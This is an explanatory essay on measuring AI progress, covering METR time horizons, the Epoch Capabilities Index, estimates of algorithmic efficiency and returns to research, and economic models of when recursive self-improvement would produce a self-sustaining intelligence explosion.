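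By 2026 the tasks were becoming too short to measure the models' horizons. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would easily cost more than a million dollars.

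### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that puts the figure at about a working week, although 27 hours is less than four eight-hour days. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

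The models did worse at tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving at tasks that are hard to score.

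Doubling times have gone from seven months to four to 3.6, but the record so far looks more like one move to a steeper exponential than the steadily shrinking doubling time that might suggest an explosion. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace as in November. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November. The estimates are rough, and METR changed its tasks along the way.

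### Where time horizons mislead

A tenfold rise in the horizon doesn't always represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and let the data determine how difficulty for an AI rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that half-hour tasks were only slightly harder for AI models than two-minute ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

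This casts some doubt on the speed-up in 2024. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and the best model in March 2025 had one of about an hour. Leading models therefore crossed the flat stretch about when the doubling time seemed to fall, and an AI improving at a constant rate would have shown a burst of progress there. The flat stretch can't explain fast growth since then, because horizons have been far above 30 minutes.

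The growth rate also depends on the tasks. METR's post on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports a doubling time of under three months on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real programming problems. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI. Some spatial puzzles take people seconds, yet AI models that can do much longer tasks in other areas fail at them.

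Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on the messiest half of the tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons at 80 per cent success with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from other scores, and the companies' tasks differed from METR's, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But a gap this large is good evidence that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do 27 hours of an employee's ordinary work.

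### Putting benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. Early models all score near zero on it, and later ones all score near 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by linking many benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The equation is:

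score = σ(s(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent.

If two models take the same easy test and one also takes a hard test, the easy test shows how far apart the models are. We can then place the hard test's difficulty relative to both models, even though one never took it. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values of C, D and s that best fitted all the scores at once. They did not use release dates or compute in the fit.

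ECI scores have no natural zero or unit, so both have to be chosen. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the gap between them. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models were gaining about 13 points a year, or roughly one point a month.

Like Elo, the ECI is a logarithmic scale. On any given benchmark, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor. A doubling time for the ECI would be meaningless, because it would depend on where the scale's zero was set. Acceleration on this scale means that the number of points gained per year increases.

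Ho and colleagues also found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). A steady gain in points therefore corresponds to an exponentially growing horizon, and doubling the yearly gain would halve the horizon's doubling time.

The method's main assumption is that one number can describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's models showed the reverse. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would also double its influence without any change in the models. Still, *Messier* (2026) used a different mix of benchmarks and ranked 74 models in much the same order as the ECI (rank correlation 0.84). This is good evidence that the order is sound, but it doesn't test the distances between models, which are what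 matter for acceleration.

### Inferring effective compute

Nobody can read effective compute off a machine. Training compute is a physical quantity that outsiders can estimate, but the algorithmic efficiency that multiplies it has to be inferred. Ho and colleagues start from this equation:

C = k ln(F) + q

F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and q is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from families of Llama models, which Meta trained at several sizes with the same methods, so differences within a family come from compute. Calculating q for other models then showed how it rose over time.

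On average k was 0.168, and q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But only three families had enough data, and the results ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50.

The value of k also affects how fast effective compute appears to grow. The table converts a single year of progress, at the average pace Ho and colleagues found, into each measure:

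| Measure | Gain in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | about 13 points | not meaningful |
| Time horizon | 7.6-fold | 4.1 months |
| Effective compute if k = 0.20 | 16-fold | 3.0 months |
| Effective compute if k = 0.168 | 26-fold | 2.5 months |
| Effective compute if k = 0.12 | 98-fold | 1.8 months |

Anyone who compares doubling times from two sources could easily mistake a difference between rows for an acceleration.

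Ho and colleagues think the most important problem is that better algorithms may change k as well as q. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a small model but cuts it tenfold for a very large one. A company that adopts the method for small models and then moves to very large ones will record a further fivefold gain in efficiency, even if its researchers invent nothing else. The method therefore has no single efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues assumed that gains were the same at every model size because they lacked the data to check.

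A software-driven explosion assumes a fixed supply of chips. If part of the measured progress in algorithms came from using them at larger and larger scale, that part would stop when the supply of chips stopped growing, and the historical rate would overstate what software research can achieve alone.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

According to Ord, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. It is capability per unit of input, where the inputs include training data, built-in knowledge and compute. Chollet rejects the idea that a list of abilities measures intelligence. If one program reaches master level at chess after 10,000 practice games and another needs ten million, they have the same skill, but on this view the first is more intelligent if their other inputs are equal.

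The two programs would score the same on the ECI and the time horizon. Algorithmic efficiency comes closer to Chollet's idea, since it measures capability per unit of training compute, but it doesn't measure how much data a system needs or how well it learns something new after training. By Chollet's definition, a company that improved its models only by adding data and chips would not have made them more intelligent.

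Chollet's definition fits Good's argument in one respect, because a machine that learned a lot from a few experiments would be a much better researcher. But the definition also requires deciding how much each input counts. Otherwise, if one system uses half the data and twice the compute of another, nobody can say which is more intelligent.

### Where the measures agree

The time horizon and the ECI both show progress speeding up in 2024, by roughly similar factors. A fall in the horizon's doubling time from seven months to four is a 1.75-fold acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that yearly gains on their scale became 1.95 times as large from about April 2024. Since their method doesn't use human task times, the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found can't explain this result.

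The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When Ho and colleagues tried their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. Both measures also rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML, a machine-learning test in a setting that companies had not focused on in recent training. Epoch AI cautions that it could have missed a change on WeirdML because it had only about a year of earlier data.

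The measures seem to conflict for the period since late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a large speed-up on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, while METR's horizons for public models were doubling no faster in November than at the start of the year. Anthropic may have pulled ahead of the public trend, or a trend fitted to several years of models may not yet show a recent change.

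None of the three measures separates general ability from training aimed at benchmarks. Companies can train models most easily on tasks that a program can grade, and those are also the easiest tasks to put in a benchmark. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) checks benchmark results against real work. The two models roughly tie at the top of the ECI, but when Epoch AI's staff graded them on tasks from their own jobs, Fable scored 17 points higher. Neither model met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

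METR's suite comes closest to covering the abilities that improve AI research, because it includes machine-learning engineering. The ECI covers far more subjects, but many have little to do with building AI. Effective compute does not measure research ability. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would make today's kinds of AI good at work where nobody can cleanly rate the results. Such work includes choosing a research direction and designing an evaluation, and METR's staff found no useful AI output when the task was to design an evaluation. A model that can't design a useful evaluation may still write all the code for one that a person designed. Models with long horizons on checkable tasks could therefore make research much faster while people remained an essential part of Good's loop.

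## Recursive improvement loops and self-sustaining acceleration

Most people now call Good's loop "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree about how strong it has to be. A note from METR (2026) says these differences have caused a lot of confusion. The common definitions fall into three groups:

1. Contribution: AI helps to develop better AI. Elon Musk is among those who use the term this way.
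2. Full automation: AI designs and builds its own successor without people. This is Anthropic's definition.
3. Self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as chips and human researchers, stay fixed.

Usage of "recursive self-improvement" varies even within Anthropic. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark, who contrasts a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, with a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up in a compounding way. "Compounding" could mean that the growth rate stays constant or that it rises.

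An older meaning, which comes from Yudkowsky, covers only changes that make a system better at improving itself, not changes that just make it better at its tasks. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains this meaning and argues that no deployed system has convincingly met it. For example, a model that keeps revising its own answers stops getting better after a few rounds. This meaning is close to Good's, but it doesn't guarantee acceleration either, because a system may get better at finding improvements while the remaining ones get harder to find.

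### A faster exponential is still an exponential

Suppose a company's algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, and AI then doubles the speed of everything the company does. Efficiency that would have grown as e^(gt), where g is the original growth rate, now grows as e^(2gt), so the company reaches in one year the level it would have reached in two. The doubling time falls to four and a half months and then stays constant, so AI has contributed to its own development without making growth keep accelerating.

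Even A(2t) overstates progress unless the company's chips and staff also grow twice as fast. In the earlier example from Jones's model, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, efficiency grows by 12 per cent a year when the research workforce grows by 10 per cent a year. If research suddenly becomes twice as fast but the workforce keeps growing at the same rate, efficiency growth jumps to 24 per cent, falls to 16 per cent after about 12 years, and keeps falling towards 12 per cent as ideas get harder to find.

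Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration either, partly because AI might be worse at research than the people it replaces. Cunningham's survey includes the term "adequacy", Ajeya Cotra's name for the first point at which machines can just barely keep a sector running without people. A company that dismissed its researchers at that point would slow down.

Diminishing returns can also prevent acceleration even when the AI researchers are excellent. Suppose full automation makes research ten times faster, cutting the doubling time from nine months to 27 days, but λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5. The growth exponent is then 0.9, so each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the one before. Efficiency still rises a thousandfold in just over a year, even though progress slows throughout. Most people would call this an explosion, but it fails the test for self-sustaining acceleration.

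Acceleration doesn't require full automation either, as in Jones's model where machines do only part of the research.

### Multiplying and adding elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work and ask instead when acceleration sustains itself. In their basic model, current algorithms affect future ones in two ways. First, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. Second, existing algorithms directly affect how hard it is to find new ones, regardless of who is looking for them.

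Three elasticities describe these links:

- s is the direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on its own rate of improvement.
- c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.
- h is the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic improvement.

Elasticities multiply along a path. If efficiency rises by 1 per cent, capability rises by c per cent, and the rate of improvement then rises by c × h per cent. Separate paths add up, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

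s + ch > 1

For instance, if s is 0.5, c is 2 and h is 0.2, the total is 0.9 and percentage growth slows. If AI becomes more useful for research and h rises to 0.3, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates, so a modest change in one link can reverse the result.

If the three elasticities are constant, they add up to the growth exponent p, and a total above 1 leads to infinity in finite time. If they can change, growth may keep accelerating forever without reaching infinity. In Ord's example, where the rate of improvement is A log A, the total elasticity is 1 + 1/ln A, which falls towards 1 as A grows but always stays above it. It is about 1.14 when A is 1,000 and 1.07 when A is a million. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore includes this kind of runaway growth, which a definition based on reaching infinity would exclude.

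The condition also avoids part of the problem with capability scales. Replacing a capability score with its square doubles c and halves h, so their product stays the same. The choice of scale therefore doesn't affect whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates, though it still affects whether capability itself does.

The definition's main weakness is that it sets no minimum speed. With a total of 1.01 and a first doubling of nine months, the doubling time would take about 54 years to halve. This is self-sustaining acceleration, but it is too slow to call an explosion. The definition needs a time limit to match Good's idea.

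### Growth spurts and narrow progress

All three elasticities can change as AI improves. AI capability will help research less if another input runs short, such as chips for experiments or people who can judge which experiments are worth running. A shortage of good data could also stop better algorithms from producing more capable models.

Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", because AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others. If training has two equally expensive stages and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency can never double, however much AI improves that stage.

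A spurt can also end because one component is close to its limit. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can make it at most twice as fast. Improvements that are easy to check, such as reductions in the cost of running a model, will probably come fastest. A new type of model is harder to check, since someone may have to train it to find out whether it works.

AI might also get much better at improving AI without getting much better at other things. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are part of the loop. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the condition needs an extra term:

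total elasticity + change in the broad link > 1

The extra term is the percentage change in the elasticity of broad capabilities with respect to algorithmic efficiency when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the total elasticity is 1.2 and the extra term is −0.3, algorithmic efficiency accelerates, but the sum is 0.9, so the growth of broad capabilities slows.

This worry is realistic, given that METR found public models excellent at coding and optimisation but useless at designing evaluations. It also matters for the definition, because Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Narrow and general progress are unlikely to be cleanly separate, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system optimising its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very little data, which would help with almost every task.

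### When chips and money respond

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed supply of computing power. If better AI also leads to more or better chips, several loops feed one another, and checking each loop separately is not enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson and colleagues, gives a test for the whole network.

Take a made-up case with two quantities, algorithmic efficiency and compute:

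| A 1% rise in | Effect on the rate of algorithmic improvement | Effect on the rate at which compute is added |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| Compute | +0.4% | +0.6% |

Neither quantity can sustain acceleration alone, because 0.8 (for efficiency) and 0.6 (for compute) are both below 1. If efficiency rises by 1 per cent and compute by 0.65 per cent, the rate of algorithmic improvement rises by 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.65, or 1.06 per cent. The rate at which compute is added rises by 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.65, or 0.69 per cent. Each rate rises by about 1.06 times the percentage increase in the corresponding level, so both growth rates go up.

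That factor of 1.06 is the largest eigenvalue of the table. When the table multiplies every change in a combination by the same factor, that factor is an eigenvalue. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. The test works for any number of quantities, so it can also include data or several kinds of research.

For AI, the additional loops run through income, which companies can spend on data and on compute for training, experiments and automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can happen inside a single company long before it shows up in national income. Including these loops requires five more elasticities, and there is little direct evidence on one of them, the effect of AI capabilities on economic output.

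Davidson and colleagues find that growth in their model can still become explosive when there are tasks AI can't do, as long as automation advances fast enough. Much of the disagreement then becomes about how fast automation will advance, which the test can't settle.

### Three types of explosion

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, classify explosions by which parts of AI production take part in the loop. AI might improve only software, software and chip technology, or the whole chain down to mining and building chip factories:

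| Type | What AI automates | What stays fixed | Slowest step | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Chip technology and production | About three months to train a model | about 50% |
| AI technology | AI research and chip research | Factory construction | Many months to produce the new chips | about 75% |
| Full stack | All of this, plus building and running factories | Natural resources | Years to build factories | about 90% |

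The percentages are rough judgements about what would happen after full automation, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation. Davidson and colleagues base them partly on past returns to research. For hardware, each doubling of all research inputs has come with about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys. The argument for the full-stack case is simpler, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. If robot design also improves even slightly, output more than doubles.

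Two people who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether there will be an explosion, because their definitions hold different things fixed. In the made-up table, the total is 0.8 if compute is held fixed, which implies no explosion, and 1.06 if compute can respond, which implies one.

A full-stack explosion also fits Good's term "intelligence explosion" least well. If most growth came from robots building more factories of the same kind, machine intelligence would be spreading more than improving. In a related finding about the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone.

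The most likely type of intelligence explosion is not necessarily the fastest. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider plausible, software and chip technology can't sustain acceleration, so a full-stack explosion begins at roughly the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and speeds up only later. In another, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then slows down until chips catch up. Davidson and colleagues set no speed threshold, and they would count a large, one-off jump in the pace of progress as an explosion if AI progress became fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues would not call such a jump self-sustaining acceleration.

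Keeping compute fixed may also limit the gains from better algorithms. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further has no effect. Past progress does seem to have been biased towards large training runs. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If they expected a fixed supply, they would have good reason to look for different methods. Past data is therefore a doubtful guide to progress with a fixed supply of chips, and could mislead in either direction.

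### What the numbers say

To put numbers on the loop, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, experiments and automated researchers into one quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes:

r × u × c > 1

Here r is the returns to research, u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and c is the response of the ECI to algorithmic efficiency.

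They take r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. Their value for c is 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort. That requires u to exceed 1/6.5, so each point must add about 15 per cent. (All the percentages per point in this calibration are continuously compounded rates.)

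AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Anthropic's research staff later estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 ECI points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the increase is about 9 per cent per point. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.56, well below 1, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not yet self-sustaining.

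But the same paper lists higher estimates of efficiency growth. Putting them into the formula changes r, because r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. With tenfold yearly growth, for example, r is ln(10) / ln(3), or 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues don't make these substitutions, so the last two rows of this table are not their results:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research (r) | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Loop strength with a fourfold uplift |
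|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and an uplift of 9 per cent per point is enough. The result changes once efficiency growth passes about sevenfold a year. Two published estimates of that growth, both for the whole training process, therefore lead to opposite conclusions.

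The tenfold figure fits badly with the other numbers, so it doesn't show that an explosion has begun. With c at 6.5, a tenfold efficiency gain would add 15 ECI points a year, and the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute would add about 10 more, for a total of about 25. Ho and colleagues measured only about 13 points a year, though the pace was probably higher after 2024. The threefold estimate would give a total of about 17 points, which is also too high but closer. If c were 3.4, tenfold efficiency growth would match the measured 13 points, and the threshold would return to about 14 per cent.

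The fourfold uplift is also probably too high. It is the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people, who compared working with the Mythos Preview model to working with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Even with tenfold efficiency growth, an uplift below about 3.2 would not be enough.

More importantly, the poll asked only about people's output, but research also needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a fourfold uplift applies only to that third, total research effort grows by a factor of about 1.6 (the cube root of 4) under a standard formula. This is 3 per cent per ECI point, far below any threshold in the table.

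Other errors make the estimate too low. The 9 per cent is an average, and recent models have probably helped more than earlier ones. If the first 8 of the 16 points added nothing and the last 8 produced the whole fourfold uplift, the recent figure would be 17 per cent per point, which exceeds even the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that this return is probably rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

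METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. That seems right, so the measured loop strength of 0.56 should not be very reassuring. The calculation is more useful for identifying what companies would have to disclose.

One such figure is the share of their research budgets that companies spend on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that one extra ECI point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. If companies spend their budgets efficiently, u is this percentage multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending. For u to reach the 15 per cent threshold, AI labour would therefore have to take up at least half the budget. With a 7 per cent threshold, about a quarter might be enough. No company has published its share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute that goes to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six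 months.

A company could also measure u directly with a randomised trial. Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company could give some research teams Opus 4.8 and others Opus 4.7, with the same number of chips. If Opus 4.8 raised research output by only 5 per cent, the loop would be too weak to sustain itself on any of the three efficiency estimates. A 15 per cent increase would put the loop at or above the threshold for sustaining itself. The trial would need many teams, because research output varies a lot for reasons unrelated to AI.

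## Estimates of the returns to AI research

The loop strength of 0.56 depends on r, the returns to research, being 1. In the Jones model, r is λ/β, and growth in software alone can reach infinity only if r exceeds 1. Doubling all the research ever done on a technology doubles its efficiency if r is 1, but raises it by only 25 per cent if r is 0.32.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual estimate of r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Writing I for effort and dividing both sides of Jones's equation by A gives:

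(dA/dt) / A = δI^λ A^(−β)

The two growth rates are g_A and g_I. If g_A is constant, the right side must be constant too, so rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty. Then λg_I = βg_A, so g_A/g_I = λ/β.

If g_A is changing, the ratio misestimates r. In the earlier example, r is 1.2, with effort growing by 10 per cent a year and efficiency by 12 per cent. Suppose effort growth then jumps to 20 per cent. Efficiency still grows at 12 per cent at first, so the ratio drops to 0.6 and takes about nine years to rise to 0.9. Anyone relying on it during that time would wrongly rule out an explosion. AI companies have recently changed how fast they add chips and automated researchers, so current estimates probably have this problem.

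### From the US economy to chess engines

The best-known estimate covers the whole US economy. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared productivity with research effort from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and effort by 5.15 per cent, a ratio of 0.27. Their central estimate of r, assuming λ is 1, is 0.32.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) refitted the same data with a model that allows for random variation and estimated about 0.25. It also found only weak evidence that this measure of effort affected productivity at all. The two series rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that the 66 yearly observations provide roughly as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones would.

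They then estimated r for several kinds of software, which are closer to AI research. These included SAT solvers, which solve a standard type of logic problem, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints.

| Field | Measure of research effort | Ratio of growth rates | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 | Research spending divided by wages | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
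| Stockfish chess engine, 2013–2024 | Tests completed per day | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

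The ranges in the last four rows are 90 per cent intervals. Stockfish has by far the best software data, with 255 measurements of efficiency and daily counts of tests. The Stockfish estimate of 0.83 is too uncertain to exclude a true value of 1, and the simple ratio is almost three times as high.

The last four estimates each rely on a single figure for progress over the whole period, so they depend heavily on what Erdil and colleagues assumed beforehand. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and its progress figure is uncertain. Erdil and colleagues assumed that software progress had the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, because a study had found that better software helped at least as much as better hardware.

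Other forecasters build on these numbers. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, sets r at 1.25 for software and allows for about tenfold uncertainty in β. If that means roughly a factor of three either way, r could range from 0.4 to 4.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded more confidently that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which puts r above 1. They combined rates of software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of human researchers. On this view, AI systems that fully automated the research might produce dramatically better ones within months on the same chips. But the estimate is not independent of earlier work. Davidson and Tom Houlden acknowledge in *How quick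 and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that both their paper and the one by Eth and Davidson draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu (who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*) and others.

### How fast algorithms improve

For AI, even the numerator of the ratio is disputed. The commonly used figure of threefold growth a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that treats better algorithms as equivalent to a larger model and more data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pretraining.

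The 3.5-fold figure comes from a later statistical model by Parker Whitfill and others. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as covering all of training, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the study's estimate as threefold and says it is mostly about pretraining. The tenfold figure is a best guess by Anson Ho, who also worked on the threefold estimate. It covers all of training, and Ho's 80 per cent interval runs from 2 to 50.

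MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher rate because it instead measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A small model can often match a capability with little compute by learning from a larger model's outputs, and the usual accounting leaves out the larger model's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the training compute. Learning from an existing model's outputs is little help to a company trying to build a model better than any before it.

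The threefold estimate also depends on the statistical assumption that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Whitfill has argued that this is false and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Methods that compare individual models have very few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that fivefold gain every month for a year would imply an absurd 244-million-fold improvement in compute efficiency.

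If research effort triples every year, Ho's full interval gives an r between 0.6 and 3.6. The evidence that efficiency grows severalfold a year is decent, because several methods give that result, but it isn't good enough to show whether r is above or below 1.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the measured progress may have come from chips instead of research. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small language models with and without particular improvements. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the type of network it replaced.

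All the tested improvements, including the switch to transformers, together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for other advances, such as better data, brings the total to about 76, whereas the threefold-a-year estimate implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

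Most of the gap may come from gains that grow with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 2023 compute levels and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

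The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. For a series of increasingly large models that all use the same recent type of transformer, efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a standard transformer.

The value of r therefore depends on scale. At a small scale of 10^16 operations, the total gain over the period was only about 20-fold. If research effort grew by 90 per cent a year, roughly the rate behind the computer-vision estimate, r would be about 1.15 for developers who kept up with the largest models, but 0.4 for those who stayed at that small scale.

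If compute stops growing, the effect depends on how much there is when it stops. A company with a very large, fixed supply of chips would still get the full benefit of the next invention like the transformer immediately. But it would lose the extra gains that existing algorithms deliver just from running at a larger scale. It might also miss some inventions, because a method that works very well in a huge training run can look mediocre in a small test.

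The evidence is suggestive but thin. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, while the extrapolation reaches about 10^22, and nobody has run the experiment at large scale. However, the two big changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in scaling is 25 per cent larger or smaller than measured.

Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test the effect of better data, which may drive much of recent progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. If automated researchers could keep producing better training data, a fixed supply of chips would limit them less.

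### Whether thinking can replace chips

Research also needs compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of it. They used a standard economic formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

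Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weight. Labour then grows enormously while compute stays fixed:

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14.1 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |

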